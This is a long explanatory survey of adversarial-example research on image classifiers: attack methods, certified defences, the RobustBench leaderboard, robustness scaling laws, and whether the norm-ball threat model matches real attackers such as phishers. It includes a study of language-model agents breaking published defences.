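PGD users must choose a step size, a number of steps and a loss, and poor choices make a weak network look strong. Croce and Hein blamed the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss for many of these misleading results.

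Suppose a network gives a picture scores of 10 for "frog", which is correct, 8 for "truck" and 5 for "cat". The probability of "frog" is about 88%, and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss tells the attacker where to go. Now multiply all the network's scores by 100. It gives the same answer to every picture as before, but the probability of "truck" is now around $e^{-200}$, which a computer working at ordinary precision rounds to zero. The gradient becomes exactly zero and PGD stops moving. Carlini and Wagner's score difference doesn't go flat in this way, but it does grow a hundredfold. Croce and Hein proposed a loss that stays the same, the difference of logits ratio:

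$$\mathrm{DLR}(x, y) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest scores. In the example, the loss equals $-(10-8)/(10-5) = -0.4$ before and after the multiplication. One published CIFAR-10 network labelled 79.7% of pictures correctly under an attack using cross-entropy, and 41.2% under a version using this loss.

Auto-PGD adjusts the step size automatically, so the user chooses only the number of steps. It begins with steps of twice the budget and checks at set intervals whether at least three-quarters of the recent steps have raised the loss. If not, it halves the step size and resumes from the best picture found so far.

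AutoAttack, released in 2020, combines four attacks with fixed settings. The first runs Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and aims for any wrong label. The second runs Auto-PGD with a targeted form of the new loss and aims in turn at the nine highest-scoring wrong labels, which for CIFAR-10 is all of them. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest successful change, as Carlini and Wagner did. It repeatedly treats the boundary between two labels as flat near the current picture and moves towards it. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box attack that uses no gradients. It makes random changes, keeps the ones that help, and may query the network up to 5,000 times per picture.

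AutoAttack counts a picture as correctly classified only if all four of its attacks fail on it. A network by Chang Xiao and colleagues, which labelled 79.3% of clean pictures correctly, shows why such different methods are combined. FAB didn't cause it to mislabel any of those pictures. The two versions of Auto-PGD reduced its accuracy to 40.0% and 32.3%, Square Attack to 20.4%, and all four attacks together to 18.5%. Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence, not as the strongest possible attack.

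### Proofs instead of attacks

If an attack fails, a better one may still succeed. A certified defence comes with a proof that no change within a stated radius alters the network's answer. Some methods can determine exactly whether such a change exists for a given network and picture, but Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter noted in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) that nobody had made these methods work on networks larger than moderate size, around 100,000 internal values.

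Other methods are conservative, meaning they sometimes fail to certify a picture that is safe. The simplest tracks intervals through the network. If a unit computes $2a - b$, and the attacker can move $a$ between 0.4 and 0.6 and $b$ between 0.1 and 0.3, the result lies between 0.5 and 1.1. Repeating this layer by layer gives a range for every final score. If the lowest possible score for "frog" is above the highest possible score for every other label, the picture is safe. But the calculation lets $a$ and $b$ take their worst values independently, even when no single picture produces both, so in large networks the ranges usually become too wide to prove anything.

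Randomised smoothing avoids reasoning about the inside of the network. It turns any classifier $f$ into a smoothed classifier $g$. To classify a picture, $g$ adds random Gaussian noise to many copies, passes them all to $f$, and returns the most common answer. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise, $p_A$ the probability of the most common label and $p_B$ that of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that $g$ gives the same answer for every change with an L2 length below

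$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. A normally distributed quantity has a 90% chance of lying below 1.28 standard deviations above its mean, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.9) \approx 1.28$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.1) \approx -1.28$. If $\sigma = 0.5$ and the top label has a probability of at least 0.9, the runner-up has at most 0.1, and

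$$R = \frac{0.5}{2}\,(1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64$$

The formula comes from a worst-case argument. When an attacker changes the picture, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it. We know only that $f$ answers "frog" on 90% of the original cloud, so we must assume that the other 10% lies wherever it helps the attacker most. Cohen and colleagues showed that the worst arrangement is a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change, with everything beyond it labelled "truck". A boundary that cuts off 10% of the cloud lies 1.28 standard deviations from the centre, which is a distance of 0.64 here. The answer changes only when half the cloud is beyond the boundary, so the attacker has to move the centre that far. This also proves that the formula can't be improved without knowing more about $f$, because any longer change would fool some classifier with the same probabilities.

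Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each picture and accepted a 0.1% chance that a certificate is wrong. Certification took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 picture and 110 seconds per ImageNet picture. The number of copies also limits the certified radius to about $3.8\sigma$, even if all 100,000 copies get the same label.

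More noise gives larger certified radii but makes the pictures harder to recognise, even for a network trained on noisy pictures. On ImageNet, with $\sigma = 0.25$, the smoothed classifier labelled 67% of clean pictures correctly and had a certificate of radius 0.5 for 49%. With $\sigma = 1$, it labelled 44% correctly and had a certificate of radius 3 for 12%. Among earlier certified defences, only those based on smoothing had worked on ImageNet.

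Mathias Lecuyer and colleagues had already proved a first radius for smoothing using mathematics from differential privacy, a way of protecting personal data, and Bai Li and colleagues had proved a larger one. Cohen and colleagues then proved the best possible radius for Gaussian noise without further assumptions, so researchers turned to other parts of the method. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) lists adversarial training for the underlying classifier, better choices of $\sigma$, and certified regions of other shapes, along with several negative results. *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) proposes a new training loss. *Certified PEFTSmoothing* (2024) addresses the amount of computation needed to train a noise-tolerant network from scratch.

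The L-infinity norm remained difficult. An L2 radius of 0.64 around a CIFAR-10 picture covers only L-infinity attacks that change each value by less than 3 levels. Covering the usual 8 levels would require a radius of about 1.74. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the underlying classifier would then have to give the same answer on all but about one in 4,000 noisy copies.

### The toolkit in 2025 and 2026

All of these tools date from before 2025, and most are still standard. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names randomised smoothing and Lipschitz networks as two leading approaches to certification under the L2 norm. It also reports that converting L2 radii from smoothing into L-infinity radii gives state-of-the-art results for the L-infinity norm.

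A Lipschitz network has a known limit $K$ on how fast its output can change as its input changes. Suppose the sign of the output decides between two labels. If the output is 3 and $K$ is 2, no input change shorter than 1.5 in L2 distance can flip the label. Unlike a smoothing certificate, this guarantee holds with certainty and needs no sampling. Multiplying the limits of all the layers gives a valid $K$, but for an ordinary network the product is usually far too large to be useful. If each of ten layers can at most double a distance, the product is 1,024, even if the whole network never stretches a distance by more than a factor of 5.

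Researchers therefore build the layers from orthogonal matrices, which preserve distances exactly but make the networks slow to train. Most such networks had at most 32 million weights until Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, found a way to keep the matrices orthogonal during training with less computation. They trained networks with between one and two billion weights, and improved certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 1 by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz networks.

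The two approaches are closely related. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of ten years of this work, derives Cohen's radius by treating smoothing as a way to impose a Lipschitz limit that depends only on the noise. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling in smoothing with a calculation, and reports certification almost ten times as fast. Interval bounds are still used, now as a training loss. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) combines them with distillation, in which one network learns from another's outputs, and reports the best certified accuracy for ReLU networks, a common type.

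Adversarial training is still the strongest defence in practice, according to *Contract And Conquer* (2026). Bunzel describes AutoAttack as widely accepted for testing. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (June 2026) presents an add-on to adversarial training and evaluates it with the fast gradient sign method, PGD with 20 and 100 steps, the C&W loss and AutoAttack. One of the networks tested is a WideResNet-34-10, the architecture that Zhang and colleagues used for TRADES in 2019.

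## How did the field judge a defence, and how far did the scores rise?

People who propose a defence normally measure its robust accuracy themselves, and for years many of their published figures were too high. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, give an idea of how much there was to check. They used software to filter 612,495 papers from ten years of a large preprint archive. Just over 10,000 seemed to concern adversarial examples, and 1,652 of those seemed to concern defences. Both counts are rough, because the filters were set to let in some irrelevant papers rather than miss relevant ones. The same group counted more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later work had shown to be ineffective.

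### Broken in batches

Carlini and colleagues note that researchers rarely consider defeating a single defence a contribution, so attack papers usually defeat several at once by exposing a shared weakness. Carlini and Wagner defeated ten detection methods in 2017. Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner defeated eight defences in 2018, Florian Tramèr and colleagues thirteen in 2020, and Francesco Croce and colleagues nine in 2022.

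A detection method leaves the classifier unchanged and tries to recognise and reject attacked pictures. This can work well against an attacker who doesn't know about the detector, but one who does can look for a change that fools both the classifier and the detector. Gilmer and colleagues trace the dispute over detection to rules nobody had spelled out, in particular who moves first. If the attacker must commit to a method first, the attacked pictures follow a fixed distribution, and the defender can collect samples and learn to spot them. If the defender moves first, the attacker can tailor the method to the detector, so the defender has no fixed distribution to learn from. Gilmer and colleagues add that Carlini and Wagner never discussed whether the ten detectors might still help a defender who moves second.

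The 2018 paper was about masked gradients. Most attacks follow the gradient, so a defence that spoils the gradient will stop them even if it removes no adversarial examples. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 32 before the network sees it. Values of 104, 105 and 106 all become 96. Since small changes have no effect, the gradient is zero and PGD stays where it started. But an attacker with a budget of 8 levels can raise 105 to 113, which rounds to 128, so the network sees a change of 32 levels, four times what it would see without the defence.

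The standard way around this is to run the rounding as usual to get the network's answer, but compute the gradient as if the rounding left every value unchanged. The resulting gradient is only approximate, but often good enough. This technique is called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Against defences that add random noise or cropping, attackers average the gradient over many random draws.

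By July 2018, three attack papers, all co-written by Carlini and Wagner, had together shown 18 defences to be weaker than reported. Gilmer and colleagues, who cited these papers, found it "disquieting" that the field relied so heavily on one metric when later work so often falsified its reported values. Some designers of defences learned from these failures and began to build adaptive attacks against their own work. According to Croce and colleagues, Tramèr's group then found that new adaptive attacks still broke many of these defences.

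In all these exchanges, the attackers accepted the norm ball and the budget and disputed only the measurement. Clairaut did much the same when he kept Newton's law and corrected the mathematics of the moon's orbit.

### Why weak attacks passed for strong defences

Exact robust accuracy is NP-hard to compute, and attacking a network gives only an upper limit on it. The score is the same whether an attack fails because the network has no adversarial example within the budget or because the search did not find one. The people running the test usually designed the defence, and they can get a flattering result without being dishonest if they stop improving the attack once it has confirmed their idea.

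Gilmer and colleagues describe a warning sign they call hardness inversion, in which a defence's reported robustness is higher against a strictly more powerful attacker. White-box attacks should never do worse than black-box ones, because an attacker who knows the network's weights can always ignore them and use a black-box attack. Likewise, an attack that makes the network label a frog as a truck also succeeds for an attacker who would accept any wrong label. If a defence's reported accuracy is 60% against attackers who need one particular wrong label and 70% against attackers who will accept any wrong label, the attack in the second test must have been poor. Gilmer and colleagues cite a published defence with such an inversion.

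Square Attack lowered the accuracy of Chang Xiao's network more than either version of Auto-PGD did, even though only Auto-PGD had full access to the weights. This suggested that stronger attacks remained to be found. RobustBench now lists the network's robust accuracy as 7.4%, down from 18.5% under AutoAttack, after someone ran Square Attack with 30 restarts. It also notes that an adaptive attack reduced another model with the same defence to 0.16%.

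The absence of an inversion proves little, though, because an attack can be too weak in every version of the test, which would make the figures consistent but wrong.

### Guidelines, a fixed attack and a leaderboard

In 2019 nine researchers published *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, the guidelines quoted earlier on threat models. Some of them, such as Mądry, were known for defences, and others, such as Carlini and Athalye, for breaking them. They asked designers to test their own defences with attacks adapted to them, and listed checks to catch a broken attack. For example, repeating a step should do more damage than taking it once, and a larger budget should never make the attack less successful. With a large enough budget, every attack should succeed. Shaham's 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7 would have failed this last check, because at that budget the attacker can turn every picture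 grey.

The guidelines worked only if researchers followed them. AutoAttack, released a year later, gave everyone the same attack with no settings to adjust, and Croce and colleagues built the RobustBench leaderboard around it. They had several earlier attempts to learn from. Two competitions at the NeurIPS conference, in 2017 and 2018, had closing dates, so they recorded only the best defences at the time. The RobustML website collected claims and relied on volunteers to test them, but volunteers didn't do so often enough. The DEEPSEC benchmark averaged the results of several attacks, although a defence is only as good as its result against the most effective one. People with a new attack tended to try it on the public networks of Mądry and Zhang, so much so that some attacks may have become specialised to those two networks.

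RobustBench runs AutoAttack on each submitted network independently of the people who made it. If another attack reduces the network's accuracy further, the leaderboard shows the lower figure in a separate column and ranks the network by it. AutoAttack also flags when its result looks unreliable, and the organisers then try adaptive attacks and invite others to do so.

To make a fixed test meaningful, Croce and colleagues excluded three kinds of network:

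- Networks whose gradients are generally zero, because an attacker needs either slower gradient-free methods or a version of BPDA made to fit the particular defence.
- Networks that use randomness when classifying. Their answer to the same picture can vary from run to run, so even the definition of robust accuracy changes, and averaging over random draws doesn't always give a good enough attack.
- Networks that solve an optimisation problem for every picture they classify, since computing a gradient through the whole calculation is very difficult or extremely expensive.

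Defences of these kinds often make gradient attacks harder without making the network much more robust. RobustBench acknowledges that defences with a proven guarantee, such as Cohen's randomised smoothing, are an exception. Croce and colleagues admit that the rules could bias the leaderboard, but they preferred a reliable test of some defences to an unreliable test of all of them. They said they would relax the rules if someone found a standard way to test the rest.

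### AI agents as attackers

Outside those rules, and sometimes inside them, evaluating a defence requires an attack designed for it, which takes an expert's time. Carlini and colleagues tested whether language models could do this work. From the 1,652 papers, they chose 211 that definitely proposed a defence, had public code and differed enough from one another. Most of the code would not run even after a few hours' effort, usually because it relied on outdated software or lacked instructions. That left 46 papers with 51 implementations. They also took 24 defences from a Google self-study course, which had rewritten published defences as exercises in simple, readable code.

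They gave the models an agent framework with tools for reading files and for writing and running programs. The agent received a defence's code and 1,000 pictures, and had to return altered versions of the pictures, keeping the changes within the usual budget. It counted as breaking the defence if it reduced accuracy to less than half the accuracy on the unaltered pictures.

The agent had to get the defended network to classify a picture, make the network differentiable so that it had gradients, try the fast gradient sign method, and then apply that method repeatedly, as PGD does. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on the researchers' original code, completed the first step for 31 of the 51 implementations, the second for 22 and the third for 13, and it broke 11. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the models kept calling functions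 that this version didn't have. The agent also failed on masked gradients. When one operation had no gradient, the agent made one up by returning the sum of the pixel values, which gives an attacker no useful direction.

The tidy course versions were much easier to break, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24. The later conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* reports that Claude Opus 4 broke 79% of the exercises and 30% of the real implementations, and that several agents combined broke 87% and 37%. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures probably understate what current models could do.

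Carlini and colleagues warn against treating each successful attack as a refutation of the original paper, because they may have run a simplified version of the defence or chosen poor settings for it. But a working agent would let anyone test a new defence before publishing it, because the attacks cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence.

### From 44% to 74%

The RobustBench list for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 has 98 defended networks and one undefended one, which labels 94.78% of clean pictures correctly but no attacked ones. Mądry's network is 79th, with a robust accuracy of 44.04%. The leader, at 73.71%, comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). Other groups, including those of Yair Carmon, Sven Gowal, Sylvestre-Alvise Rebuffi and Zekai Wang, raised the score in steps between the two. In a name like WideResNet-34-10,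 34 is the network's depth in layers and 10 is how many times wider those layers are than in a basic version.

| Year | Work | WideResNet | Additional training pictures | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Mądry and colleagues | 34-10 | none | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | Zhang and colleagues | 34-10 | none | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2019 | Carmon and colleagues | 28-10 | unlabelled photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% |
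| 2020 | Gowal and colleagues | 70-16 | photographs | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | Rebuffi and colleagues | 70-16 | photographs | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 2023 | Wang and colleagues | 70-16 | 50 million synthetic | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 94-16 | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |

(Zhang and colleagues used a budget of 0.031, slightly under 8/255.)

Robust accuracy rose by nearly 30 points in seven years, but about three-quarters of the rise came before April 2021. Clean accuracy rose as well, so the later networks did not become more robust by getting worse at ordinary pictures. Their clean accuracy is still below that of networks trained without attacks, the best of which reaches 99.5% according to Bunzel.

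Four defences from 2019 and 2020 are at the other end of the list, with robust accuracies between 0% and 1.35%. Two of them had appeared at leading conferences.

The newest entries date from 2024. A copy of the leaderboard from April 2026 shows nothing later, and Bunzel's July 2026 comparison of 98 networks gives the same range of years. When Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, checked the project's main code repository in August 2025, the last change was from 31 March that year. Research at this budget has nevertheless continued. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, from June 2026, still uses 8/255 as its default. *MLS-Bench* (2026) tests whether AI systems can improve machine-learning methods, and one of its tasks is to write a better adversarial training procedure for the L-infinity norm. The AI system may change the training attack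 and the loss but not the network or the final test, and its procedure is compared with baselines that include PGD training and TRADES.

Masked gradients persisted under the leaderboard's rules. Three entries add a component to another group's trained network. One adds a block based on differential equations to Rebuffi's network. The other two add MeanSparse, an operation that suppresses small variations in a network's internal values, to the leading network and to a 2023 network by ShengYun Peng and colleagues. All three looked like improvements under AutoAttack, but each fell below the original network's score under a more suitable attack.

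| Original network | Its robust accuracy | With the addition, under AutoAttack | With the addition, under the best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuffi and colleagues | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| Peng and colleagues | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |

The attacks that worked against MeanSparse used BPDA, the 2018 technique. In the remaining case, the attacker made adversarial examples for Rebuffi's original network and tried them on the modified one. Bunzel uses only the AutoAttack figures and names the MeanSparse version of the leading network as the most robust. The top AutoAttack score therefore overstates the state of the art by about a point and a half, which is small compared with the errors of 2018 but about half the size of the last real advance.

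### Better training, more pictures, larger networks

The leaderboard records each network's size and training data, so we can roughly separate the causes of the rise. Mądry used WideResNet-34-10 and no additional images. The best entry with the same network and no additional images, from 2022, reaches 58.04%, so better training methods alone added about 14 points, a little under half of the total rise.

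Extra training pictures made a comparable difference. Jiequan Cui and colleagues trained a WideResNet-34-10 on the original data and reached 57.09%. They reached 67.73% with the same method and a slightly smaller network when they added 20 million synthetic pictures.

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training pictures. The first groups to train on more than these used additional photographs. Later groups used CIFAR-10 to train a generative model, a program that produces new pictures resembling its training pictures, and used its output. The supply then depended mainly on computing power, and grew from one million pictures in some of Rebuffi's experiments to 300 million in Bartoldson's.

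Larger networks also scored higher, but the gains shrank as size increased. Rebuffi's group trained four networks with the same one million synthetic pictures. A small network called PreActResNet-18 reached 56.66%, WideResNet-28-10 reached 60.73%, and WideResNet-70-16 reached 64.20%. Extending the last from 70 layers to 106 added only 0.38 points.

These comparisons are not controlled experiments, because groups differ in many details that the leaderboard doesn't list. They do suggest that by about 2021 the improvements that needed little computation had run out, and that further progress required much more. Bartoldson and colleagues tried to find out how far additional computation could raise the scores.

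### Scaling laws for robustness

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a network's performance from its size and the amount of training data. Companies use these laws to plan how they train language models. Bartoldson and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory produced the first scaling laws for adversarial training.

They trained eight sizes of WideResNet, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on between 5 and 100 million synthetic pictures. The pictures came from seven versions of three generative models, chosen to vary in quality. As a measure of quality they used the Fréchet inception distance, or FID, which compares the statistics of synthetic pictures with those of real ones. It is 0 for a perfect imitation, and ranged from 1.65 to 35.54 in these experiments. With perfect pictures, their main formula for the loss is

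$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training pictures. The loss is the one from TRADES, which combines clean and attacked performance. $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants estimated from the runs. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data grows. $E$ is the loss that remains however large both become. For imperfect pictures, $B$ and $E$ take different values that depend on the FID.

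The formula shows how to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger network and more pictures. With good pictures, the two should grow at nearly the same rate, so a hundred times the computation should go to a network about 9 times as large, trained on about 11 times as many pictures. With the worst pictures, most of the extra computation should go into the network, because adding more bad pictures helps less.

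By this standard, Wang's group had used too large a network and too few images. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this by training a WideResNet-82-8, which has 79 million weights, with the same amount of computation that Wang's group had used for a network with 267 million. The smaller network reached 71.59%, against 70.69% for Wang's. Another network, trained only on synthetic images, reached 71.7%. The record of 73.71% came from a WideResNet-94-16, whose training processed 500 million images, counting repeats, and took more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations.

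In the formula, $E$ is about 0.48 with perfect synthetic pictures. It predicts that training with $10^{25}$ operations, up to ten thousand times as many as the record network needed, would lower the loss only to 0.53. Bartoldson and colleagues converted these losses into accuracies and found that robust accuracy would level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024.

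The prediction extends a fitted curve across nine orders of magnitude, so it could easily be wrong. It also assumes that training methods don't change, and Bartoldson and colleagues say that progress will need more efficient algorithms and better architectures. A second version of the formula, which treats data quality differently, gave a similar value for the remaining loss, 0.52, but both versions were fitted to the same family of networks on the same small images.

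### Pictures that people get wrong

The limit might be below 100% because the formula is wrong, or because some attacked pictures are impossible to classify correctly. Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 of 10,000 test pictures that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team labelled each attacked picture and marked their confidence as high or low. GPT-4, a language model that can process images, labelled them too. The three people then labelled the unaltered versions.

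On average, people's accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked pictures than on the originals, and everyone's fell by at least 21%. People got about 64% of the attacked pictures right, while GPT-4 got 44%. Assuming people would have made no mistakes on the 7,371 pictures the network classified correctly, their average accuracy on the full test would be 90.46%, close to the limit the formula predicts.

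The team counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four labellers gave the original label or if one gave it with high confidence. By that rule, 727 of the 2,629 pictures were invalid. In 39% of these, most labellers chose the same wrong label as the network, and the attack had in effect changed the picture into one of a different animal or vehicle. The others no longer showed anything clearly.

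The study is small, and the labellers knew what they were looking for. Their judgements about blurry 32-by-32 pictures also depend on the chosen threshold for validity. Still, carelessness can't easily explain a fall of at least 21% for every labeller, since they did much better on the same pictures before the attack.

The result bears on the argument for the norm ball, because Croce and colleagues took the leaderboard's budgets from earlier work on the understanding that changes of that size preserve the correct label. This is false for about 7% of the CIFAR-10 test set. The problem may have become visible only because defences improved. Bartoldson and colleagues cite a finding by Guy Gaziv and colleagues that attacked pictures fool people more easily when the attack targets a robust network. A pattern that means nothing to a person can fool an ordinary network, but to fool a robust one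 the attacker often has to add features of another object.

Invalid pictures do not explain most of the network's errors. Removing them from the test raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%, but it also raises the estimated human score from 90.46% to 96.46%, so the network remains about 17 points behind.

Bartoldson and colleagues propose that people identify the invalid pictures and exclude them from the benchmark, and they call for new attacks that produce only valid ones. The first proposal would be awkward to maintain because AutoAttack makes different pictures for each network. A picture that is invalid in one test may be valid in the next, so somebody would have to keep checking them by eye, which the norm ball had made unnecessary.

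## Did the threat model describe any real attacker?

The RobustBench scores assume an attacker who receives a random picture, knows everything about the classifier and may change each pixel value by at most 8 levels. In 2018 Gilmer and colleagues looked for someone with a reason to attack under these limits. They sorted attackers by how freely each could choose an input, and searched for a real product or service that each kind would threaten.

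### Five kinds of freedom

| Kind of attack | What the attacker may submit | Real case |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | A given picture, with changes that nobody can see | None found |
| Content-preserving change | A given picture, changed in any way that keeps its content | Pirated sports broadcasts |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything a person would take for ordinary input | Disguises that fool face-recognition cameras |
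| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content or does the required job | Spam and malware |
| Unconstrained input | Anything | Unlocking a stolen phone |

Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get it past software that scans for copyrighted broadcasts. The match must stay watchable, but the viewers want the stream to get through and don't mind a cropped picture or a wide border. Pirates have filmed television screens and hidden films inside 360-degree videos.

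A non-suspicious input has to get past a human onlooker who has never seen the original. Gilmer and colleagues imagine a group barred from an area where cameras check faces and guards watch for odd behaviour. The group only needs to get one member inside, in any disguise that passes for an uncovered face. Another example is a television advertisement with a hidden command that a voice assistant obeys. They concede this example is weaker, because it requires that someone be in the room to deceive and that the assistant not confirm the command aloud.

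Spammers and malware authors can compose an input from scratch, as long as it delivers the advertisement or does the damage. If a stolen phone unlocks by face recognition, the thief can hold anything up to the camera. Hackers had already reported fooling the iPhone X.

The norm ball most closely matches the first kind of attack, the only kind without a real case. A subtle change can help an attacker go unnoticed for longer or deny the attack more easily. But an attacker who can't make a subtle change can make a bigger one or start from a different picture. Gilmer and colleagues called their examples sketches and acknowledged that a realistic case of the first kind might still turn up.

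### Stop signs, malware, faces and cheques

Papers on defences named some threats but rarely discussed them at length. For each threat, Gilmer and colleagues asked whether the attacker would have to keep the change to the input small, and whether the attacker had an easier way to get the same result.

The most common example was an attacker who alters a stop sign so that self-driving cars misread it. Ivan Evtimov and colleagues fooled a classifier in 2017 by putting stickers on a sign, but the stickers were easy to see. An attacker can also put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and against any classifier. Designers of self-driving cars have to plan for missing and misread signs even without attackers, because wind knocks signs down and some pedestrians wear T-shirts with speed limits printed on them. Carlini and colleagues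 still listed road signs among their examples in 2019, but added in a footnote that attackers may have little financial reason to harm self-driving cars.

Two papers proposed ways to protect malware detectors against attackers who change only a few of the features the detector uses. Malware authors have no reason to accept that limit, or to start from a randomly chosen piece of existing malware. Some already encrypt the harmful part of a program and randomise the code that decrypts it, so each copy looks different but does the same thing.

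The usual citation for face recognition was Mahmood Sharif and colleagues, who had made eyeglass frames that caused a system to mistake the wearer for someone else. If there is a guard at the checkpoint, an intruder would do better with a good prosthetic disguise, which fools the guard as well as the camera. If there is no guard, or the guard doesn't compare faces, the disguise doesn't have to stay close to the intruder's own face.

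Nicolas Papernot and colleagues suggested that a fraudster could alter a cheque so that a machine reads a larger amount than the one written on it. A bank teller who looked at the image would see the mismatch and reverse the payment. Ordinary forgery leaves no such mismatch and doesn't depend on fooling a classifier.

In each case, Gilmer's group judged what a sensible criminal would do. They had not studied criminals, and they admitted that they didn't know all the relevant facts about these systems.

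### The test set attack

Gilmer and colleagues also described an attacker who submits unaltered pictures, such as those in a public test set, until the classifier gets one wrong. They called this the test set attack. Every defence they surveyed was vulnerable to it, because none classified all unaltered pictures correctly.

Many defences help an attacker who submits random pictures until the network misclassifies one. Adversarial training lowered the clean accuracy of Mądry's larger CIFAR-10 network from 95.2% to 87.3%, which reduced the average number of attempts this attacker needs from about 21 to about 8.

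People without training in machine learning can attack in this way. The popular phone app Not Hotdog told users whether a picture contained a hot dog, and Gilmer and colleagues collected examples from Twitter of users who had fooled it. The pictures included a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume.

Robust accuracy already counts errors on unaltered pictures, so the test set attack doesn't show that the leaderboard misranks networks under its own rules. An attacker who can run PGD will do far more damage to an ordinary network than to Mądry's. The defended network is the worse choice only if most attackers don't compute perturbations.

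Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors about this, and the paper gives his view in a separate section. He argued that a randomly drawn test set may not resemble the inputs a classifier receives in use. He thought that for security, the number of errors usually matters less than whether an attacker can easily find one, repeat it and use it against other models. The fast gradient sign method causes an error almost every time on an undefended network, even though the images it produces are a tiny fraction of all possible images.

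Goodfellow proposed choosing between models by estimating how often an attacker will be present, since it is usually too optimistic to assume "never" and too pessimistic to assume "always". A graph from his work with Harini Kannan and Alexey Kurakin compares an undefended model with two defended ones. One of the defences, adversarial logit pairing, was worth using only if norm-bounded attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. The other, a form of PGD training, was never the best choice. Goodfellow added in a footnote that studying small perturbations can be useful basic research if it reveals something fundamental about networks, and that it may later matter for security.

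### What attackers were doing

Evtimov and Tadayoshi Kohno, who had both worked on the stop-sign stickers, later examined deployed systems with a group at Microsoft. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) describes what they learned from full access to machine-learning systems with millions of users. They agreed with Gilmer's group that the usual kind of adversarial example was not a significant concern for such systems. Most of the attackers who mattered could not make small, precise changes to a model's input, and those who could were also able to make large ones. Many weaknesses came from the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models. The team found that attackers rarely succeeded at the first attempt, even with complete knowledge of the system, so it helps to cut off anyone who submits several bad inputs in a row.

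Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for evidence of adversarial examples in real attacks. They first searched a public database of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. The keyword "evasion" returned 2 results and "adversarial machine learning" returned 6.

They then turned to a security company whose software detects phishing pages, which imitate a real company's website to steal passwords. The software uses several image classifiers, including some that recognise logos, and passes a page to human analysts when it can't classify it confidently. In July 2022 this happened with 9,174 pages that imitated the most frequently targeted websites. Two of the researchers went through screenshots of these pages until they had found 100 that might be adversarial examples, which took 4,600 screenshots. Most of the others they viewed were hard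 to classify simply because they differed from the software's training data, for example by using a new logo.

Of the 100 pages, 25 changed the style of the company's name, 23 had a blurry logo, 20 had a cropped one, and 16 left out the company's name. Some used more than one trick. One page misspelled "Password" as "Passwrd". Apruzzese and colleagues note that phishers have used such tricks for decades to stop software from reading text in images. They say they cannot prove that no attacker used gradients, but consider it unlikely when easier methods work.

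The sample contains only pages that left the software uncertain. A page that made the software confidently wrong would never have reached the analysts, and gradient attacks are good at causing confident errors. The study shows that simple tricks are common, but it can't be used to estimate how rare sophisticated ones are.

The same paper reports on a 2021 competition in which contestants altered ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams succeeded with every page and every detector. The winners, a team of two, sent the fewest queries to the detectors, 320. They had planned to build a copy of the detectors and attack that, but this takes many queries, so they used their knowledge of phishing to alter the pages' code by hand. They took 42 days. The third-place contestant worked alone and finished in 12 days, using 608 queries. Researchers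 often measure the effort an attack requires by counting queries, and by that measure the 42-day attack required less effort than the 12-day one.

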